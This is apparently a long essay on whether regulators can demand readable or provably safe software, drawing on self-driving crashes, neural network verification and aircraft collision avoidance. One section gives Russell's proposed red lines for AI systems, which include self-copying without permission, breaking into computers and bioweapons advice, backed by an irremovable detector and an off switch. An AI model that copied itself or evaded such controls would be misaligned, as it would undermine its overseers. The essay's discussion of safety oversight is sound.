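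The unstable labels were bad input to the software that predicted her path. Discarding her past movement whenever the label changed was a bad specification, as was assuming that pedestrians use crosswalks. A reviewer could have questioned either decision without knowing how the car produced its labels.

Another written rule barred emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and the design relied on the human operator to intervene. The NTSB found that the software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so the rule prevented emergency braking. *Blind Spot* explains that Uber had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic, so the rule was partly a remedy for ghost braking.

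A rough calculation shows its effect. At 40 miles per hour, the car was about 21 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes had taken half a second to respond and then slowed the car by 8 metres per second every second, it would have hit her at about 25 miles per hour instead of 39. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at the lower speed.

After the crash, Uber rewrote much of the software. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told investigators the new version would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim, but it suggests that engineers could find and fix the faults once they looked. Fortune also notes that the Uber unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB's six recommendations concern safety management, assessment of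 developers' safety reports and state approval of road tests, and none of them requires or excludes a programming method.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause for Cruise. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, but misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A camera on its left side showed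 the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track her.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. Engineers commonly write such a response as an explicit rule, and if Cruise did, an inspector who read it might have approved it. The car had bad input about the collision and its own position. The specification was also inadequate because it let the car move after hitting someone without first establishing where that person was. In its reported findings, Exponent did not attribute the accident to a coding error.

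Regulators had trouble learning even what the car had done. A law firm's review, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that the company did not point out the dragging when it briefed officials the next day. It relied instead on a video that some of them probably could not see properly because of poor internet connections. Even if regulators could have read the car's source code, they would still have needed an honest account of the accident.

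Three accidents cannot show how often inspection prevents harm, because faults that reviewers catch don't cause crashes. But in all three, readers could find the weakness in the explicit logic only by asking what would happen if its inputs were wrong. A requirement to write readable rules does not ensure that anyone will ask that question.

### Checking every decision automatically

The computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, with various colleagues, propose a way to check explicit decisions more thoroughly than a human reader can. In their design, a symbolic program called a rational agent makes the system's high-level choices, while other software, which may be learned, handles perception and moment-to-moment control. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes such agents in terms of beliefs, goals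 and intentions. Its framework has one layer for reactions, a second for the written rules a system should follow, and a third for more general principles that apply in situations those rules do not cover.

This structure records both what a system did and why. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a speeding car. It might have had a false belief about the speed limit, or it might have inferred that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. The two cases need different repairs, and an investigator could tell them apart by examining the agent's beliefs. When a high-level decision causes an accident, such a record would also address part of Japan's concern about reconstructing crashes.

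A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests whether each one meets the specification. A very small agent illustrates the process. It decides what a car should do after a collision, and it has three beliefs, each either true or false: that a collision has happened (*C*), that the impact was on the side (*S*), and that a person may be under the car (*P*). It follows the first rule that applies:

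1. If *C* and *P*, stop and stay still.
2. If *C* and *S*, pull over to the kerb.
3. If *C*, stop and stay still.
4. Otherwise, keep driving.

Under the specification, the agent must choose to stop and stay still whenever *C* and *P* are both true. Three beliefs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. *C* and *P* are both true in two of these, one with a side impact and one without, and rule 1 applies to both, so the agent meets the specification. If a programmer had put the rule about pulling over first, the checker would have returned a counterexample in which all three beliefs are true and the car pulls over with someone underneath.

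Anyone can check eight combinations of beliefs by hand, but thirty beliefs have more than a billion combinations. In a real system, beliefs also change over time, so the order of events matters. Automatic checking can find mistakes in such a system that a reader would probably miss, such as two sensible rules that conflict only in a rare situation.

However, the proof is about the agent's beliefs and doesn't show that they are true. If the agent made the Cruise car's mistakes, believing that the impact was on the side and that nobody was under the car, it would follow rule 2 and drag the pedestrian while fully meeting its specification. The proof also doesn't show that the brakes will work when the agent decides to stop, or that stopping is right everywhere, such as on a railway crossing. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written safety standards into formal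 specifications that a tool could check, so people still have to choose what to prove.

Even with these limits, checking the agent removes one source of error. If its decisions are correct for every combination of beliefs, engineers can concentrate on how the car forms those beliefs. This benefit is greatest where high-level decisions are complicated and the beliefs are easy to establish. It is small for a pedestrian brake, because deciding to brake is simple and recognising the pedestrian is hard.

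### Rule bases too large to read

A symbolic system can be too large for people to follow. An expert system, for example, may apply thousands of rules gathered from specialists. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) draws on ten years of work with such systems. Each rule has an exact meaning, but the rules are numerous and often lack a hierarchy that would let an inspector check one group at a time. Developers also often fail to specify what the whole system is supposed to do. Terrier compares these systems to neural networks, because individual elements of either can be hard to trace back to a requirement.

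Checking a list of rules gets harder quickly as the list grows, because rules can interact. A list of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs, any of which might conflict, and some conflicts involve three or more rules. Rudin warns that people can handle only about five to nine items at once, and that older algorithms could produce 200 conditions when five would have been just as accurate.

A long list can still explain individual decisions well. In one of Rudin's examples, a lender refuses a loan if any one of many conditions is true, so the applicant needs to see only the condition that applied. A safety inspector, however, must examine the whole list to show that no combination of circumstances leads to a dangerous decision. Terrier thinks large symbolic systems can be made checkable if specialists in formal methods work with the developers from the beginning, or if the developers use a design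 language that guarantees properties such as consistency. A rule that required symbolic software but neither of these measures could produce systems that people can read line by line but cannot understand as a whole.

### Networks built to be readable

The assumption that learned systems must be opaque has also weakened. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that expresses its predictions in terms of features people can interpret. The network matched XGBoost, a strong opaque method, on two data sets and was slightly less accurate on three.

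Language models are a much harder case. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. A transformer's weights are the parameters that connect its parts. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each layer's tables to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each part of the network then had few connections, so there was less to trace.

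For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail at the task. The parts that remained, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, while deleting everything else did not, which is good evidence that they had found the parts responsible.

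Reading a circuit also exposed a fault in one model, which decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close such lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Inspecting a learned system had therefore revealed a safety-relevant kind of input, one that causes errors, before any user encountered it.

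Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, and the more complicated circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the network. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports that sparse models perform worse, need much more computing power and are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

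Other researchers are trying to reduce the performance loss or the human labour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to propose a meaning for each nonzero weight, so people don't have to choose a task first. It also describes a design by Drori that joins a sparse core to an ordinary output stage and recovers more of the lost performance.

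A model may not always need special training to be readable. Researchers often use an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activity of a language model's neurons into more understandable features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the neurons of ordinary language models could describe the models' computation just as sparsely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports a public dispute over how readable neurons are. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026, after an audit of the model Qwen3-32B, that most are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this uses the word "readable" too loosely.

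The dispute matters for regulation because an inspector may know what each neuron in a network responds to and still be unable to predict what the neurons will do together. An expert system with thousands of readable rules can have the same problem.

These results make it hard to write a sound rule against opaque software. A ban on neural networks would exclude the circuit with nine connections and allow an expert system that nobody can follow. A ban on opacity would need a test of readability, and Rudin accepts that no single definition suits every field. The stronger mandate would also require regulators to decide whether a readable model has "the same level of performance" if it needs 100 times the computing power. In a car, this affects safety as well as cost. If an ordinary detector takes 0.05 seconds to process an image, a version that needed 100 times the computation would take five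 seconds on the same computer. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 100 metres before it could respond.

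## Whether developers should have to prove safety

A regulator who cannot define a readable system could instead require the developer to prove that the software is safe, without regulating its internals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes such a rule. It specifies no technique, but it could still keep today's large learned models off the market.

### Red lines and giant birds

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that somebody delivers a finished system and others then have to fix it. Russell compares this to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. In Russell's view, developers should instead build systems that are safe by construction, from parts they understand and can analyse, as engineers do with a nuclear power plant. One suitable technique is probabilistic programming,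 in which people write an explicit model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

That is advice to developers. Russell makes a separate proposal for regulators. He accepts that "safe" is too vague to prove, and therefore proposes that governments draw a few red lines around obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. Before release, the developer would have to show with high confidence that its system will not cross these lines. A detector that nobody can remove, combined with an off switch, would serve as a backup.

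AI companies reply that nobody can make such confident statements about their systems. Russell answers that this is a result of the technology they chose. He imagines an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds instead of developing the Wright brothers' aeroplane, until the birds had wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and could carry passengers. When the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the birds, the agency replies that in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. It tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that the birds are safe, and the breeders then persuade Congress to abolish the rules.

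The red lines form an outcome rule. If developers of large learned models cannot meet the burden of proof, the rule excludes those models as effectively as a ban would, but only until someone finds a way to supply the evidence.

Russell is less clear about what counts as proof. In the story, the agency wants a "very high probability" of safety. Russell also gives medicines as a model, and they go on sale after clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence. But Russell also wants computer hardware that won't run any program without a formal proof of its safety, using a 1990s technique called proof-carrying code. A developer with excellent trial results but no formal proof would meet only the first standard. The hardware check would also be a kind of method rule, since it prescribes formal verification even though it leaves the design open.

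The comparison with birds also assumes that an alternative, like the aeroplane, is available. If no other technology can do the job, requiring proof means that the job does not get done, and Russell concedes that the alternatives are not ready to replace chatbots. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that within a decade developers would return to modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw sensor data. Four years later, the leading general-purpose systems are still large neural networks. Russell adds in the essay that machines can learn such modular representations from data, so even his preferred design is not purely symbolic.

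### What a guarantee says

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes three components that a developer would have to submit. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

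Prebet and colleagues' simplest car has all three. The world model describes how the car moves between decisions, the specification is that its distance *p* from the forbidden point stays positive, and the proof shows that the rule *p* + *Tv* > 0 achieves this. If chance plays a part, for example because the brakes sometimes respond late, the guarantee becomes a probability:

Pr<sub>*M*</sub>(*S* holds until time *H*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

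Here *M* is the world model with the AI system acting in it, *S* is the specification, *H* is the length of time the guarantee covers, and *ε* is an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The length of time matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, and the developer has proved only that each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification. In 100 hours the controller makes 3.6 million decisions. If the risks are independent and as large as the proof allows, the chance of no violation in that time is (1 − 0.000001)<sup>3,600,000</sup>, or about 3%.

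The world model matters even more. Let *δ* be the probability that the real world departs from the model in a way that affects safety. A violation can happen while the model is accurate, with probability at most *ε*, or while it is not, with probability at most *δ*, so the total probability is at most *ε* + *δ*. If the proof gives an *ε* of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the model is wrong, the developer can claim only that the probability of a violation is at most about one in ten thousand. Making *ε* a thousand times smaller would barely change that figure.

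Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers but do not restrict how they build the AI. A neural network is acceptable if someone can prove that it has the required property. A large model that nobody can verify could also design a small controller and write a proof for it, and only the controller would have to run in the machine. Developers could therefore still use large learned models for engineering, even if the burden of proof kept those models out of the finished product.

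### What can be proved about neural networks

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

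Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can also receive any of the inputs in between. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used formal verification to cover whole ranges of inputs. One of their properties is that when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict. They defined the situation precisely:

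| Input | Range covered |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Relative heading of the other aircraft | At least 3.10 radians (within 2.4° of the opposite course) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | At least 960 feet per second |

Each network contains 300 nodes called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any given set of nodes that output zero, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, and a program can easily check the property. But 300 nodes with two states each have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The Reluplex algorithm avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that would break the property, keeps track of the highest and lowest value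 that each node could have, and examines a node's two states separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise. Often the limits on a few nodes determine the states of all the others.

Reluplex needed 52,080 such splits and just under eight hours to check all 42 networks to which this property applied. It found no input that violated the property. The result holds for every combination of inputs in the table, which no amount of simulation could establish.

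But the proof covers less than its description suggests. At these speeds, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. Even a strong turn, at 3° per second, would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the networks will not give a false all-clear at the last moment, but it does not show that their advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work, which would have to combine the networks with a model of how aircraft move.

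Reluplex also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct the network by retraining. Reluplex ran out of time on a property that covered almost every possible encounter. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the error was in the specification. Katz and colleagues caution that Reluplex rounds numbers, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct. They also proved that checking this kind of property is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow, at least in the worst cases.

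Verification tools have since improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 3,373 verification problems on 467 networks in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property being checked in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

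Judged by network size alone, this progress looks greater than it is. Many of the image questions concern only whether a tiny change to a picture can change the network's answer. In one set, on robot cameras, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Transformers are still much harder to verify. The set on transformers that classify images used two networks that the researchers had deliberately shrunk to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, whereas leading language models have billions. The two networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

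Networks that are easier to verify may also perform worse. One group of image classifiers was specially trained to make proofs possible. When the proofs had to cover changes to each pixel of up to 8/255 of its full range, the better of two networks labelled 58% of unaltered images correctly, and a verification tool could prove about 35% of its answers both correct and stable under those changes. A regulator that required such proofs for a pedestrian detector might therefore get one that misses more pedestrians.

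The tools can also be wrong. One entrant, an unfinished prototype, gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. Others can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that none exists, they mostly have to trust the tool. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs that others can check, the kind Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier would have to produce.

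### Objections from the open road

Even a perfect verification tool needs a specification, and road rules are a poor source of one because they can conflict. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore. One official driving handbook advises drivers to leave a metre when they pass a parked vehicle, while another prohibits them from crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly beside such a line on a narrow road, a car cannot pass without breaking one of the rules, so no proof can show that it will always pass and obey both.

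Formal methods can at least reveal this conflict before the car encounters it, but people still have to decide which rule should take priority. Russell himself wrote in a 2022 essay that there is very little chance of specifying objectives "completely and correctly" for machines in the real world. Requiring proof that a system respects red lines avoids much of this problem, because red lines describe a few things the system must never do instead of everything it should achieve.

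Some red lines are much easier to define than others. A rule that a system must never copy its own parameters to another machine is mostly about memory and network traffic, which engineers can describe exactly. Breaking into a computer is harder to define, because a security tester hired by the owner may enter the same commands as a criminal. Advice on biological weapons is harder still, because the same paragraph might help a medical student or a terrorist, and a user can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. These difficulties apply to both symbolic and learned software, so they are no reason to prefer one over the other.

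A second objection is that a proof's guarantees, in Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' words, "relate to the model and not the actual system". Engineers can partly answer this by making the model broader. For example, it can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, instead of predicting where she will go. A proof based on this model covers whatever she does within that limit. But it also makes the car more cautious. After two seconds she could be anywhere within six metres, so a car that allowed for every possibility would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

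Engineers can also add a run-time monitor that checks whether events still fit the model and switches to a fallback if they do not. This protects people only if the monitor detects the change in time and the fallback is safe in the new situation. Pulling over was meant to be a safe response for the Cruise taxi, but the taxi dragged a woman along the road as it did so.

An imperfect model can still reveal faults that tests miss. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three functions. One planned its path, another braked hard if the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a third limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray from its path, so it braked. The steering limit was stricter at the lower speed, so the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection. Formal analysis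 traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters. Each function worked properly by itself, so testing them separately would not have found the fault.

A third difficulty is that a controller acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong. Engineers can include known errors in the model. Suppose the car's measured distance from the forbidden point is *q*, and the true distance is never more than *e* metres shorter. The rule *q* − *e* + *Tv* > 0 then keeps the car safe despite the error. With a reading of 10 metres, a possible error of 1 metre and half a second between decisions, the car must approach more slowly than 18 metres per second, instead of 20.

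The same approach would have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX. A proof about MCAS that assumed correct sensor readings could have succeeded. If the model had allowed the sensor to read 21 degrees too high, the proof would have failed, and the failure would have shown engineers the design fault.

A margin does not help when a detector misses a pedestrian, because the controller then acts as if that person were not there. Engineers can still estimate how often this happens and include the figure in a probabilistic proof, as Cleaveland and colleagues did. But the estimate comes from testing, so the final guarantee is limited by how well testing can measure rare failures, even if every other part of the car is symbolic and fully verified.

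### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields, under mathematical guarantees.

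One part of the programme pays for theory and tools. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, researchers are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs that a computer can check efficiently. The languages are also meant to describe neural network controllers, so the programme does not depend on symbolic ones. Some theory projects have closed, but others, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, are still active.

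Another part was supposed to develop AI that could do the modelling and proving, but ARIA cancelled it in late 2025. ARIA (2025) says that the programme's leaders would probably not have selected any team. After watching the last four or five leading models improve, they expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default", without public funding.

The programme then moved towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first ones. The programme now aims to use large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a funding call, closed in July 2026, to test whether formal methods become practical for cyber defence when AI does much of the work. The call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified cyber defences, and £2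 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because models can match reality more closely there. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it, whereas a car's safety also depends on pedestrians, weather and worn brakes. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would not show that the approach works for driverless cars.

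### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to require so much expert labour that few companies could consider them. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, spent about 20 person-years, including work on tools, verifying 8,700 lines of code in an operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware. A regulator who required similar proofs for every safety-critical program would have halted much useful work.

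AI has greatly weakened this objection. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. No regulator could read 17 million lines, but the checking program does that. People have to check only that the proof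 starts from accepted assumptions and that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

AI can also write software along with a proof that it meets its specification. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that a computer could verify, in *A benchmark for vericoding*. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. Models have improved considerably since then.

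They can build verification tools too. Two people using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. It answered 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, which a large research group had developed over many years. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers from Vibecheck.

Even if proofs become easy to produce, they cannot establish something false. If some unusual series of questions makes a chatbot explain how to build a biological weapon, no AI can prove that the chatbot never does so. The developer must first change the system so that it never does, and Russell may be right that today's large models would need a different design for that. Even when a system is safe, the proof can be too long for any computer to produce.

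Mathematicians agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone could prove it, and its proof needed no model of roads or sensors. For a driverless car, somebody must still write the specification and justify the world model. AI can draft both, but checking the proof by computer does not show whether they are adequate. For example, a developer could prove that its car never hits a pedestrian it has detected, but a car that detected no pedestrians would also meet that specification.

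Developers can therefore bear the burden of proof, but they should not alone decide what they have to prove. A regulator should approve the specification and have independent experts examine the world model, including the data behind any claim about sensors. British law does not yet require this for the most capable AI models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's rules.

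Now that proofs take less work, it is also more reasonable to require them for the parts of a system that engineers can specify exactly. The effort involved is no longer a good excuse for not proving that a car's software never overrides a braking command. For a pedestrian detector, a regulator would still have to accept statistical evidence, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like.

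## What safety may be lost by excluding a method

The main safety argument against excluding a method is that someone may die whom the excluded method would have saved. If a regulator rejects a pedestrian detector because the evidence for it is statistical, no proven detector is available to replace it, so the car brakes by some cruder method or does not brake by itself at all. The argument assumes that nobody can write certain safety tasks down as rules, and that learned or computed software does those tasks better than whatever the regulator still permits. If both assumptions hold, a ban leads to some deaths even though it also prevents some failures.

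The loss to the public depends on the task, and it doesn't always involve lives. Sovrano and Masetti list uses of AI that they think IEC 61508 in effect forbids, including detecting anomalies in nuclear power plants, finding faults in sensitive railway components and predicting which alarms in a chemical plant will switch on and off repeatedly. They are mainly interested in saving energy and cutting emissions, and they do not estimate how many accidents these systems would prevent.

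### Recognising pedestrians

The argument is strongest for pedestrian detection, because every serious method has involved learning for decades. A well-known detector from 2005 used hand-designed measurements of edge direction in each small patch of an image, but a training procedure set how much each measurement counted. Benenson, Omran and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?*, report that this detector missed 68% of reasonably visible pedestrians on a standard benchmark, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, while the best detector in their comparison missed 22%. Two years later, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?*, reduced the miss rate to below 10% by using a neural network to learn the measurements as well.

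A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the car brake for any solid object in its path, which radar can detect without machine learning. But the car could not tell a person about to step off the kerb from a lamp post. It would have to slow down for both, which means braking without cause for lamp posts, or for neither, which means braking too late if the person stepped out.

Automatic brakes that recognise pedestrians prevent injuries. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2022 that American cars with such brakes had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without them, though she found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night. Her study did not compare kinds of software, so it does not measure how much of the benefit comes from machine learning. Still, a ban on learned detectors would have removed most of these brakes from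 the market, because nobody had a hand-written detector to replace the learned ones.

Engineers still have serious doubts about learned perception. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of experts, identifies five shortcomings. Three also appear in the draft amendment to the railway standard: gaps in the training data, networks that engineers cannot inspect, and attacks that make small changes to an input. The other two are that training rarely eliminates errors and that existing methods have difficulty recognising unfamiliar inputs.

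The committee notes that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a test in which software names the object in a photograph, while critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion. It considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

Those two numbers measure different things, and the true gap is probably smaller than comparing them suggests. ImageNet has a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds, and confusing two breeds would not endanger anyone. A car also takes many images of the same pedestrian, so it can recover if it misses the pedestrian in one of them. But the gap cannot be calculated by multiplying the error rates of separate images, because the misses are not independent. If the training data contains no images of people lying in the road, for example, the detector may miss such a person in every image.

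The five shortcomings don't make a hand-written detector any better. The National Academies conclude that engineers must design the rest of the system for uncertain perception, for example by having a car slow down and leave more room when it meets something unfamiliar. The committee explains that developers turn to machine learning because it lets machines operate in "open worlds", which nobody has fully mapped or modelled. It is also cautious about neuro-symbolic systems, which it says work mainly in simulation and have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. A regulator who required such systems for perception would therefore be relying on a less proven technique.

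### Computing the advice instead of writing it

Aircraft collision avoidance allows a more direct comparison because engineers have built it in two ways. Large airliners worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The current version, TCAS II, follows rules that people wrote.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the main steps TCAS follows in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both figures are small, it works out what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives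 enough.

Real pilots and sensors make errors and respond in unexpected ways, so the designers added many more rules to handle this. Even experts no longer understand all of these rules. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the logic contains rules "whose justification has been lost".

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended too. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and instructing the other crew to climb instead. Its rules did not allow that reversal. The designers later added a rule for this situation, but pilots can depart from the expected response in many other ways.

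TCAS's successor, ACAS X, handles such variation differently. Its designers describe how aircraft and pilots might move, with a probability for each possibility, and assign a cost to each bad outcome. A near-collision has a very high cost, an alert has a low one, and reversing an earlier instruction costs something in between. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every situation. Let *s* be the current situation, *a* an action such as "climb" or "no alert", and *s*′ a situation that might follow. The lowest expected cost from *s* onwards is:

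*J*(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the action and *P* is the probability that *s*′ follows. The computer uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and working backwards one step at a time.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the risk of a near-collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% after an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 200 without the alert and 10 + 10 = 20 with it, so the system issues the instruction. When the aircraft are further apart, the risks might be 0.05% and 0.01%. The expected penalty is then 5 without an alert and 11 with one, so the system gives no alert. The threshold for alerting follows from the penalties and probabilities, so nobody has to write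 a rule for it.

The real calculation covers up to 10 million situations and takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table of about 300 megabytes, and the aircraft looks up the best action in this table every second. Because sensors are imperfect, the system uses a range of possible positions for the other aircraft instead of a single estimate.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compared TCAS and ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of American radar data. It counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For every 1,000 of these that would happen without any system, 36 happened with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. These totals include near-collisions that the systems caused by moving an aircraft into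 danger, and ACAS X caused half as many of those as TCAS.

A system can easily reduce collisions by sounding the alarm more often, but pilots may then stop trusting it. In simulations of more than 100,000 real encounters, ACAS X issued 50% fewer alerts than TCAS (59% according to the abstract), and 28% fewer of the disruptive ones that order a climb or descent. The first three versions had issued more disruptive alerts than TCAS. The designers fixed this by adding a penalty that grew with the difference between what the aircraft was doing and what the alert required. They went through nine versions in fifteen months, whereas a few changes to TCAS had taken nearly six years, including formal validation.

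These results come from ACAS X's designers. They used the same recorded encounters to tune the system and to count its alerts, so the alert figures may make it look somewhat better than it is. All the figures also depend on the designers' models of pilots and sensors. But the reduction in collision risk is large, and they tested TCAS on the same simulated encounters.

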